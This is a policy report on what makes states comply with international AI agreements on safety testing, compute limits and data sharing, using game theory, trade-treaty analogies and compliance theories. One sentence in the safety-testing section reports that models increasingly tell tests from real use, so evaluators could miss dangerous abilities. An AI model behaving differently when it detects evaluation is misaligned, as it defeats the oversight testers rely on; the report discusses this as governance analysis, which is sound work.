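# International cooperation on AI safety testing, compute limits and data sharing: what makes states comply

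## What states promise one another on AI, and what counts as keeping the promise

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises between governments about how they, and the companies they regulate, will build, test and use AI systems. This report focuses on promises about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone break into a network or design a weapon, and some researchers fear that people will lose control of later systems altogether.

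Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found three reasons why researchers want agreements between states in addition to national rules. The supply chain for AI hardware runs through several countries, so a single government can check little by itself. Harm from AI can cross borders. And a state worried about falling behind may neglect safety unless its rivals accept the same restraint.

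### Three kinds of commitment

Safety testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before or after release. A treaty clause might require a government institute to test, before release, any model that scores above an agreed level on an examination in biology or computer security. But nobody knows what a model can do until somebody has examined it, so the clause needs an earlier trigger. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. A state could therefore fully keep its promise to test and still allow the release of a dangerous model.

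The second kind of commitment is a limit on compute, or computing power. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic steps on specialised processors (AI chips) to adjust the model's internal numbers. Each step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for a training run is a rough measure of its size. Data centres house the chips by the thousand, along with their power supply and cooling.

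The most detailed draft of a limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes halting progress towards AI much smarter than people. Under Article IV, each party agrees to conduct no training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. Sixteen H100 chips, a common type from the American firm Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in three hours if every chip ran at its rated speed, though in practice none does.

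Compute limits use the number of operations in a training run as a proxy for how dangerous the model might be. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by the finished model's capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict these beforehand. Operations can be counted. However, better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, which makes a fixed limit outdated, and most drafters expect to revise their numbers. They also disagree on the initial limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, compares eight proposals, four of which forbid training above a set level. Those levels range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The European Union's AI Act instead uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that carry "systemic risk". Companies may lawfully train models above that threshold, but they take on extra duties.

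Data sharing means that states pass one another test results, incident reports, datasets or access to models. A clause might require each party to tell the others of any serious AI incident within ten days of learning of it. Deadlines in days are normal in treaties, and Scher and colleagues propose that parties give 14 days' notice before they move AI chips and update their register of large chip clusters every 90 days. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two countries have agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, but it mentions no deadline. If a state under a reporting duty files no reports for a year, its partners cannot easily tell whether it had no incidents, failed to notice them, or chose not to report them.

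### Compliance, depth and effectiveness

Compliance means that a state's conduct matches what it promised, whether or not the promise changed that conduct. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP, and one party has no large data centre and would never have trained anything above 10^23. That state always complies, but its compliance is no evidence that the treaty works. Depth is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway, and the treaty has no depth for this state. Effectiveness means that an agreement changes conduct or outcomes compared with what would have happened without it, and the treaty is not effective in this state's case either.

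Suppose a second party had planned a run of 10^27 FLOP but, because of the treaty, trains at 3 × 10^25 instead. It is in breach, at three times the limit, but it has also cut its largest run more than thirtyfold. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (2014), an essay in international law, defines effectiveness by whether law changed a state's behaviour. By that standard, the treaty was effective only for the party in breach.

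Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with their treaties with little enforcement, but denied that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. States often write treaties that require little more of them than they would have done anyway, and a high rate of compliance may reflect only that. Early AI agreements are likely to be shallow and to have good compliance records, which would be weak evidence that more demanding agreements could work without enforcement.

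Participation, meaning whether states join an agreement and stay in it, is also separate from compliance, because a state outside an agreement cannot breach it. Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026) reported that eleven governments signed a voluntary pledge in November 2026 to reduce the environmental damage from AI, and that the United States and China did not. Even if all eleven complied fully, the pledge would not cover the two leading AI powers.

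Of these four properties, effectiveness is the one that matters in the end, and it is the hardest to measure. Analysts can count members and breaches, but they can only estimate what AI models a state would have trained without the treaty, and the state has an incentive to exaggerate how much it gave up.

### Legal form, verification and enforcement

A treaty binds its parties under international law, while a political declaration only records an intention, so a government that drops it breaks no law but may damage its reputation. Governments care about the difference. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord but would not commit themselves to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A treaty can still require little of its parties. The UN climate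 convention of 1992, for example, merely encouraged states to stabilise their emissions, and numerical limits for some developed countries came only with the later Kyoto Protocol.

A state may also leave a treaty without breaching it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) applies this to a compute cap and recommends an exit clause with four months' notice, because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre and the remaining parties could therefore react before an outsider caught up. Under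 such a clause, a state that gave notice, waited four months and then trained a model above the cap would have complied throughout.

Verification means gathering and judging information on whether the parties comply, for example by having inspectors count the chips in a data centre. Enforcement means penalising a breach, for example with sanctions after the count comes out wrong, or physically preventing one. Some proposed devices would do both, such as chips that run only while other parties supply a digital key. Finke assumes that no such device is available. In that case, he argues, only minor material pressures would bind the great powers, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He concedes that it is uncertain how much a good reputation will be worth to a state with advanced AI.

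As of late November 2026, public sources show no binding international compute limit in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of what chips can be made to report or block, found in April that international proposals were still at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage" and relied on technical mechanisms that were not yet ready. Nothing public since then has changed that. The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen in November concerns human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which Washington introduced the same week, are unilateral.

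### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model in game theory, describes how two states might fail to agree on a limit that both would welcome. In this example, two states have promised to respect a compute cap, and each must decide whether to keep the promise without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell of the table is the value of the result to State A, and the second is its value to State B. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

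| | State B keeps the cap | State B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A breaks the cap** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the cap, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks the cap, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. A does better by breaking the cap in both cases, and the same holds for B. So both break it and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

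The worst position for A is to hold back alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In September 2026, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports this and adds that the executive who had proposed slower development conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

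Verification and enforcement can make keeping the promise the better choice. Suppose a breach has an even chance of being detected, and the other state can then impose a penalty worth 3 points. The expected penalty is 1.5 points. Breaking the cap now brings A 2.5 instead of 4 if B keeps it, and 0.5 instead of 2 if B breaks it, so A does better to keep its promise either way. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty, so deterrence requires both. No world government exists to impose the penalty, so the parties have to do it themselves, for instance by resuming their own training. An agreement is self-enforcing if every party prefers to join and keep it on these terms.

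It is not at all clear that rivalry over AI has this structure. A government convinced that unrestrained development would probably end in catastrophe for everyone might value joint restraint above a secret lead. With the 3 and the 4 in the table swapped to reflect that preference, each state wants to keep the cap as long as the other does. Each then needs assurance that the other will keep it, and punishment matters much less. Disagreement over how dangerous AI is therefore leads to disagreement over how difficult an agreement would be.

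### Governments promise, companies train

The table simplifies by treating each state as a single actor that decides how much compute to use. Private firms build most frontier AI, so a government that signs a cap is making a promise about other people's conduct. Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party therefore agrees not to conduct forbidden training itself and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so.

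To keep such a promise, a state needs domestic law. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Commerce Department issued regulations to make American firms comply. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances. Much of the equivalent law for AI does not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn parts of it into law. In many places, a government that promised other states it would test every dangerous model would have no legal power to make a firm hand over its model.

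Jurisdiction is also complicated because a company in one country can rent chips in another. The American restrictions of November 2026 extend to overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. A treaty would have to settle whether a run there counts against the state where the chips are located or the state where the company is based, because otherwise each state could treat it as the other's responsibility.

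Private developers also make a breach harder to interpret. When a forbidden training run comes to light, the government may have ordered it, ignored it or known nothing about it. Other states might sensibly respond to weak regulation by helping with inspections, whereas a deliberate violation calls for a penalty. They will often be unable to tell which has happened, and a government that did order the run will blame the company.

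### What each kind of evidence can contribute

There is no binding compute limit to study, so what would make states comply has to be inferred from other material. Economic theory and formal models can show what follows from a given set of aims and fears, as the table above does, but those aims and fears are assumptions that need their own justification. Statistical studies of treaties draw on what many states actually did. However, states choose which treaties to join and help to write the terms, so a correlation between membership and good conduct may be weak evidence of what the treaty caused. Laboratory experiments avoid this selection problem by assigning the rules to the players, but they use volunteers playing for small sums rather than governments dealing with national security.

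Case histories of arms control and safety inspection show how states behave when the stakes are real, but there are few of them, and missiles are easier to count than training runs. Technical research can establish whether an inspector could detect a breach at all, regardless of anyone's motives, and a negative answer would undermine much of the theory. AI declarations and controls on chip exports provide direct evidence about AI. But most of the declarations require too little for compliance to prove much, and export controls show how one state coerces another, which is at best indirect evidence about a limit that both have accepted.

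## Economic theory: how gains from AI safety agreements differ from gains from trade

Trade agreements are an obvious model for an AI agreement because governments have kept them going for decades without a higher authority to enforce them, and statistical comparisons suggest that they work better than most other treaties. But the economic explanation of why trade agreements hold depends on features of the gains from trade, and the gains from AI safety have only some of those features.

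### Why governments sign trade agreements

*The WTO* (Bagwell and Staiger 2009), a survey of research on the World Trade Organization, explains why large countries need a treaty to cut their tariffs, which are taxes on imports. When a large importer taxes a product, it buys less of it, and foreign exporters lower their prices to keep selling there. The exporters therefore pay part of the tax, which gives the importer a reason not to cut the tariff on its own, despite the standard lesson of economics that a tariff mainly hurts the country that imposes it. This explanation is called the terms-of-trade theory, because a country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to its imports.

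An invented example shows the incentive to impose a tariff. Country A imports 100 million tonnes of steel a year from country B at $100 a tonne, then imposes a tariff of $20 a tonne. The price inside A rises to $110, the price B's exporters receive falls to $90, and imports drop to 90 million tonnes. A collects $1.8 billion, half from its own buyers and half from B's exporters. A gains the exporters' $900 million but loses $50 million because its buyers give up some steel that was worth more to them than it cost, so it is $850 million better off. B loses the same $900 million plus $50 million from lost sales, a total of $950 million. Together, the two countries are $100 million poorer.

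B imports the same amount of another product from A at the same price, and can impose the same tariff. If both impose the tariff, each gains $850 million from its own and loses $950 million from the other's, so each ends up $100 million worse off than under free trade. Yet each does better with a tariff than without one, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reciprocal tariff cuts resolve it.

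A small country cannot push down the world price, so its own buyers pay the whole tariff, but it may still want one to protect a favoured industry. Staiger (2021), in *A World Trading System for the Twenty-First Century*, points out that a world of small countries could be full of tariffs and still have no use for a trade agreement, because no country would be shifting costs onto another. The theory therefore requires only that governments want relief from each other's tariffs, not that they believe in free trade.

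Staiger offers two pieces of evidence. Among 15 countries outside the trading system, those with more power to push down foreign prices had higher tariffs. Five countries that joined the WTO after its creation in 1995 agreed to larger cuts on the products where they had more of that power. Both patterns fit the theory, although they are correlations. Staiger also acknowledges that recent studies of the first Trump administration's tariffs cast doubt on whether foreigners paid much of them, at least in the short run. If exporters do not lower their prices, a tariff mainly hurts the country that imposes it, even when it is imposed in retaliation.

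According to a rival account, the commitment theory, governments sign trade agreements to restrict their own future choices. Bagwell and Staiger describe a model by Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare in which an industry lobbies the government of a small country for protection. Investors expect this and invest too much in the protected industry. The lobby compensates the government for the later damage from the tariff but not for the earlier misdirected investment, so the government would like to rule out protection in advance. Bagwell and Staiger find some empirical support for the theory, but say that most work on it has not tried to explain the WTO's main rules. A government might similarly sign an AI agreement because it expects its own AI companies to lobby against safety rules later. It would then have a reason to comply that did not depend entirely on what other states did.

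### How WTO members answer a breach

The WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), are based on two principles. Reciprocity means countries open their markets to one another by equivalent amounts. Non-discrimination means a member charges the same tariff on a product whichever member supplies it, with some exceptions. If a member breaks its promise and does not correct the breach, the injured member can ask for permission to withdraw concessions of equivalent value.

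In the steel example, if B answers A's tariff with its own, B's loss shrinks from $950 million to $100 million, and A's gain of $850 million becomes a loss of $100 million. Each government now takes the same amount from the other's exporters, so the transfers cancel out and only the waste remains. More generally, Staiger notes that a matched response puts a large country in the position of a small one, because the large country can no longer profit at foreigners' expense. After the United States raised tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, the EU responded in proportion, and the United States never imposed its threatened tariffs on European cars.

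Matched responses are possible because market access is divisible. Negotiators can trade it product by product, and arbitrators can put a price on its loss. In a dispute over American duties on Spanish olives, an arbitrator found that the EU had suffered $13.64 million in harm and could impose trade measures of equal value, according to MLex's *WTO arbitrator rules against US Commerce in ripe olives case* (2025). Market access is also excludable, because the EU can raise duties on American goods without raising them on anyone else's. Exporters need access for every shipment, so a country under retaliation keeps losing until it complies.

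The procedure is slow. The EU brought the olives case in 2019, and WTO members authorised its countermeasures only in December 2025. Retaliation under WTO rules does not make up for losses before it starts, so a government can gain by dragging out a case. Spamann's *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice* disputes the common view that retaliation restores the balance between the parties.

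Bagwell and Staiger argue that, beyond these limited penalties, the fear of a general trade war holds the system together. A government that stopped respecting the rules altogether would risk starting one, even though there is no "world jail" for its leaders. Small countries have less power to threaten others because their tariffs barely move foreign prices, so they bear most of the cost of retaliating themselves. Developing countries proposed in 1965 that members should be able to retaliate collectively against a large country, and Mexico later suggested letting states trade their right to retaliate. Most states would be in a similar position under an AI agreement, because they have no frontier developers or advanced chip factories and therefore little to withhold.

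### The blocked Appellate Body

Until 2019, a government that lost a WTO case could appeal to a standing court, the Appellate Body. The United States then blocked new appointments, complaining that the court had created obligations members never accepted. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 132 members asked for the 102nd time to begin filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused.

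The court cannot hear appeals, but governments can still file them. An appeal "into the void" stops a ruling from taking effect, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. In February 2026 the United States appealed against a ruling on tax credits to the court it was itself keeping empty, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

WTO enforcement has weakened but not collapsed. The WTO had recorded 55 new cases as of October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) counted four appeals into the void over the past year, along with three resolutions and three settlements. In 2020, members including China, Brazil and the EU created a substitute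 appeals process that uses arbitrators, but it binds only the governments that join.

The incentive to retaliate does not depend on the court, because a government can always raise a tariff without permission. But without the court, members lose a neutral judgment of who broke the rules and how large a response is fair, so each side may regard the other's retaliation as a new breach. An AI agreement faces the same risk if one powerful state can stop an inspectorate or tribunal from working by withholding its consent to appointments.

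### AI restraint as a public good

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it, and one person's use of it does not leave less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples, and examines how far AI safety belongs with them. If a compute limit prevents a disaster that would have crossed borders, it also protects the states that ignored the limit, so each state is tempted to let others bear the burden of complying.

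In a simple example, ten similar states decide whether to restrain their AI development. Each state that does so loses 3.5 and gives a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten restrain themselves, each receives 10 and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5. If one state abandons restraint, the benefit to every state falls to 9. That state keeps all 9, while each of the others is left with 5.5. It is better off than before because it avoids a loss of 3.5 and gives up a benefit of only 1.

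The nine could respond as a trading country would, by withdrawing the same concession, which here means ending their own restraint. Everyone would then get 0, so the leaver would lose 9, but each of the nine would also lose 5.5.

| | Tariffs between two countries ($ million, compared with free trade) | Restraint among ten states (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 0 each | 6.5 each |
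| One breaks away | +850 for the breaker, −950 for the other | 9 for the leaver, 5.5 for each of the others |
| The rest respond in kind | −100 each | 0 each |
| What the response does for those who make it | Gain of 850 | Loss of 5.5 each |

The leaver can predict that the other nine will do better by continuing without it, so it has reason to doubt a threat to stop restraining themselves. If it believed the threat, a partial response would be enough to deter it. If three of the nine stopped, the leaver's payoff would fall to 6, slightly less than the 6.5 it had as a member. But the payoff for the six states still restraining themselves would also fall, to 2.5 each. B can aim its tariff at A, whereas extra danger from AI development falls on everyone. This is one reason theorists often expect only small coalitions to hold together. The nine could try to punish the leaver in another way,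 such as by restricting access to their markets, but the enforcement would then come from trade.

Staiger draws a similar contrast between tariffs and climate change. Tariffs do harm through prices, and trade rules can alter how those prices respond. But a matching response to carbon emissions does nothing to cancel the harm they do through the atmosphere. A dangerous AI model that spread across borders would be more like carbon emissions.

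A threat to resume training is more believable, however, when fewer states are party to the agreement. In the earlier two-state example, a state left keeping a compute cap alone does better by breaking it too, because no cooperation remains to protect. If one of ten states leaves, the other nine still have most of the cooperation to protect. In this respect, an agreement that depended mainly on the United States and China would resemble the tariff example more closely than a broad treaty among many equal states would.

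### Weakest links, best shots and sums

The ten-state example assumes that contributions add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities, and Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts global public goods in much the same way. A weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution, as the protection from a sea wall depends on its lowest stretch. A best-shot good depends on the single largest effort, as when one country deflects an asteroid and makes everyone safe.

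A compute limit could be a summed good or a weakest-link good, depending on what the danger is. If every very large training run adds a small chance of disaster, each state's restraint reduces the total risk and the ten-state example applies. If a single run could produce a system that nobody can control, restraint by nine states achieves nothing if the tenth goes ahead. Suppose in this second case that each state receives the benefit of 10 only if all ten restrain themselves. A state that leaves the agreement reduces its own payoff from 6.5 to 0, so it has no reason to leave if it accepts this account of the danger. The other nine drop to −3.5 each, and each can raise its payoff to 0 by abandoning restraint too.

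That makes a weakest-link agreement easier to enforce among governments that agree about the risk. It also makes the agreement very fragile, because a single state that thinks the danger is imaginary will expect to save 3.5 and lose nothing by breaking it. A state that agrees about the danger but cannot control its own companies would do as much harm.

Inventing a reliable safety test is largely a best-shot task, because an institute that finds a good way to measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon can give the method to every other institute. Applying the test is closer to a weakest-link task. If one country does not require testing, a developer may be able to release an untested model from there, so the rules of the laxest government matter more than the effort of the best institute.

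Data sharing also provides more than one kind of public good. Incident reports are mostly cumulative, because a pattern that is invisible in one country's reports may appear in the combined reports of ten. A warning about a specific flaw is closer to a best-shot good, because only one state needs to find the flaw. States with enough resources may supply best-shot goods without a treaty because they benefit enough themselves. Blomquist and colleagues note that great powers acting this way could write standards that suit their own interests, and that uncoordinated action could still encourage a race. With best-shot goods, deciding who pays and getting the leading state to share what it has are therefore bigger problems than punishing breaches.

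### Where the gains do resemble trade

Mutual recognition means that states accept the results of one another's safety tests. Suppose ten countries each require their own test before a model goes on sale, and each test costs $2 million. A developer selling in all ten pays $20 million. If the countries recognise one another's results, the developer pays $2 million.

These savings are divisible and excludable, and they recur with every new model. If one government approves its companies' models without testing them properly, the other nine can stop accepting its certificates. Like a tariff, this retaliation helps the countries that impose it, since it protects them and they lose little. But the penalty is mild, because the excluded country's developers can have each model tested again in one of the other nine countries for $2 million. That might deter careless testing, but it is very small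 compared with the possible value of a lead in frontier AI.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a demand for simpler rules. There are more than 1,400 international standards related to AI, it reports, and companies do not know which principles and standards to follow. Consistent rules would make trade easier and prevent companies from shopping around for the most convenient regulator. Mutual recognition by itself can make such shopping around worse, because if every country accepts every other country's certificate, a developer will prefer the easiest test. Countries would need to agree on how strict a test has to be, and then check one another's work.

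There is also less duplicate testing to eliminate than in the example, because most AI risk management is still voluntary. A developer that faces no compulsory tests saves nothing when governments recognise each other's results. These gains will grow only as more governments pass testing laws.

Data access can provide similar gains. States could keep test results or incident reports in a shared database that only members can open. Economists call this a club good because members can use the data without depleting it and can exclude outsiders. A state that stopped contributing would lose access to everyone else's data, while the other members would lose only that state's contributions. Membership would then be worth something even to a state that cared little about global safety.

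Withholding safety data from an excluded state can harm the members too. Suppose they learn that a widely used model can be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, and they don't warn a state they have expelled. Attackers could then exploit the flaw there to reach targets in the members' own countries. A sensible agreement might restrict routine data to members and send urgent warnings to everyone, but this would make exclusion a weaker punishment.

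### Rivalry and breaches that cannot be undone

The analysis so far assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff. Rivals may also care about who gains more, which scholars of international relations call a concern for relative gains. A government could refuse an agreement that made it richer if a military rival would gain more. Trade raises this problem too, but a small advantage in steel exports seldom threatens the other country's security. A lead in AI might, if it brought better weapons or faster scientific progress.

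The ten-state example can include this concern. Suppose each state adds two points to its payoff for every point it is ahead of its main rival, and subtracts two for every point it is behind. If all ten restrain themselves, there is no gap, so each still gets 6.5. A state that leaves gets 9 while its rival gets 5.5. With the 3.5-point gap included, the leaver values the outcome at 16 and the rival values it at −1.5, so the rival would rather see the whole agreement end and get 0. Rivalry thus makes leaving much more attractive, but it also makes the threat to retaliate more believable. Which effect is stronger in practice depends largely on how quickly the rival can detect a breach and catch up.

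Concern about relative gains also discourages data sharing. Blomquist and colleagues observe that countries may keep safety tools private to preserve a technological advantage, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. Some safety research also improves a model's abilities. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it easier to control and more useful to an army. A government asked to share the method would have to weigh the safety benefit against the help it would give a rival.

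Breaches of AI safety agreements are also harder to undo than breaches of trade agreements. The damage to B's exporters largely stops once A lifts its tariff, but a model trained above an agreed limit still exists after the state promises to comply. Other states cannot restore the earlier position by withdrawing a concession. The government could delete the model, but other states would struggle to confirm that no copy remained, and the engineers would keep what they had learned.

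Retaliation may not deter the breach either. It works by threatening a state with later losses, but a state attempting a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden breach that aims at a decisive lead, may expect to be strong enough by then to ignore the threat. Retaliation must therefore come while it can still make a difference, and that period may be short. The olives case took about six years to reach authorised countermeasures, whereas a large data centre could in principle exceed the lowest proposed training limit within hours.

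Governments could correct many other AI breaches, such as filing an incident report late, turning away an inspector or installing more chips than they had declared. Their partners could respond in steps, as WTO members do. A compute agreement could therefore impose duties that apply well before the dangerous act, such as requiring states to declare chips when they install them. If a state breached that duty, the others would have time to respond before it finished a forbidden training run.

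### Is AI safety really a public good?

One objection to this whole analysis is that AI safety is not a pure public good. Blomquist and colleagues accept much of this objection. They distinguish the broad benefit of safe AI, which is hard to deny to anyone, from the means of producing it, since researchers and chips are scarce and owners can keep testing tools to themselves. They also note that many safety problems appear locally first, and that national or regional measures on nuclear, aviation and food safety came before international standards.

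A state has no incentive to leave an agreement if its own restraint benefits it more than it costs. If restraint in the ten-state example instead gave 4 to the state that practises it and 1 to each of the other nine, still at a cost of 3.5, each state would gain 0.5 from its own restraint whatever the others did. With all ten taking part, each would get 9.5, while a state that left would get only 9, so no penalty would be needed to keep it in.

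This objection holds for much ordinary safety testing. A government that checks a medical chatbot protects its own patients first, so it has reason to run such checks even without a treaty. An agreement that required nothing more would have very little depth. The objection is weaker for the dangers that motivate compute limits. A country that abandons a profitable training run bears the cost itself, but much of the protection from a global catastrophe goes to people in other countries.

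The assumption of ten equal states also needs correcting, because only a few states can currently develop frontier AI. Restraint by one of them may be worth far more than restraint by all the others. Blomquist and colleagues warn that describing safety as everyone's responsibility could make the states and companies with the most control over it less accountable. A treaty between two leading powers could provide most of the benefit even if the remaining states contributed almost nothing.

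## Theories of why states join and keep agreements

A government may break its promise to restrain AI because it gains by doing so, or it may sincerely intend to keep the promise but fail. Scholars of international relations disagree about which is more common, and therefore about whether a treaty should rely more on penalties or on technical help. Separate theories address how many states would join a demanding agreement.

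### The managerial view

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally keep their treaties. They acknowledge that nobody can prove either this assumption or the opposite one, that states break treaties whenever it benefits them. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to measure its overall compliance.

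Some theorists assume that states generally intend to keep their agreements, because governments spend years negotiating a treaty and need not sign one that conflicts with their interests. Afterwards, officials save effort by following the agreed rule instead of working out again whether it benefits them, and anyone in a ministry who openly proposes a violation will struggle to persuade colleagues.

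According to Chayes and Chayes, apparent breaches often have one of three causes. Sometimes the rule is unclear. GATT prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their American sales "voluntarily", and lawyers could argue either way about whether that was a breach. Sometimes the state lacks the capacity to comply. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. Sometimes the state needs more time, and may appear to be in breach while it is still passing laws and replacing equipment.

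Chayes and Chayes propose better ways to settle disputes over meaning, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. In their account, enforcement is mostly persuasion. The other parties ask a suspected violator to explain itself and examine each excuse, until it must either obey or openly defy the treaty. They cite a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow said the radar was for tracking spacecraft. After years of argument, it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. But Washington had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, so persuasion was not the only pressure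 on Moscow.

The managerial view predicts that many early breaches of AI agreements will be unintentional. A compute cap might not specify whether to count the operations used to adapt a model that another company trained. A small testing institute might miss its deadlines because it cannot hire enough specialists. In such cases, a committee that interprets the rules and a team of visiting testers would do more good than sanctions.

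According to the theory, treaties can also survive some cheating, much as traffic police tolerate drivers slightly above the speed limit. Chayes and Chayes accept that states tolerate less cheating when security is at stake. The ABM Treaty could survive one illegal radar because the radar did not upset the strategic balance. An AI agreement could likewise survive late incident reports, but perhaps not a single forbidden training run if that run produced an uncontrollable system.

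### The enforcement view

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom attribute much good compliance to shallow promises. They compare treaties to the music a school orchestra chooses. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

A model of tariffs shows why agreements that require larger changes in policy need stronger enforcement. Two states begin with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for a set number of periods. When states discount the future by about 5% per period, the threat of a two-period punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Larger cuts require longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a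 cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs the modellers chose, but in general some agreements require larger changes than the available threats can enforce.

They find the same pattern in the history of trade. Under GATT, members authorised retaliation only once. When members agreed to much deeper commitments and created the WTO, they also made authorisation of retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

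The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder for the theory to explain because they required deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs and his co-authors reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the cuts may have differed less from what would have happened without the treaties. That is plausible, but a similar defence could explain away almost any deep treaty that lacked penalties.

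Both schools cite oil pollution by tankers as evidence. From 1954, states limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but inspectors could rarely measure it and compliance was poor. In 1978 they began to require separate tanks for ballast water, which officials could check in port, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes credit the better rule design. Downs and his co-authors point out that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since ports could use the penalty only because the new rule was easy to check. An AI treaty might similarly achieve higher compliance with a duty to register chips than with a limit on computing operations that inspectors cannot count.

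The enforcement school predicts that states will keep AI promises that require little of them and break demanding ones unless they would lose enough by doing so. Downs and his co-authors concede that their argument fails if few international problems resemble the prisoner's dilemma, and it is uncertain whether rivalry over AI resembles it.

### Patience and detection

The tariff model is a repeated game, in which the same states face the same choice every round. A simpler version shows how much compliance depends on detection. Two states have agreed on a compute cap. In each round, a state gets C (cooperation) if both keep the cap, T (temptation) if it cheats undetected, and P (breakdown) once the agreement has collapsed. T is larger than C, which is larger than P. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's.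 If d is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81.

A state that always keeps the cap gets C + dC + d²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets T for k rounds, until the other side detects the breach, and P in every later round. That adds up to [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d). Keeping the cap is at least as good as cheating if

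C ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k,

which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

With T = 5, C = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so d must be at least 0.5 if detection takes one round and at least about 0.79 if it takes three. For a state whose d is 0.7, keeping the cap is worth 10. Cheating is worth about 7.3 if the other side detects it after one round and about 12.1 if detection takes three, so inspections that cut detection time from three rounds to one would be enough to make this state comply.

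The discount factor, d, reflects both a government's patience and how likely it thinks the agreement is to remain relevant. A government that sees a 20% chance in each round that the agreement will become irrelevant cannot have a d above 0.8, however much it cares about the future. A d of 0.8 is barely enough to sustain cooperation when detection takes three rounds and is too low when it takes four.

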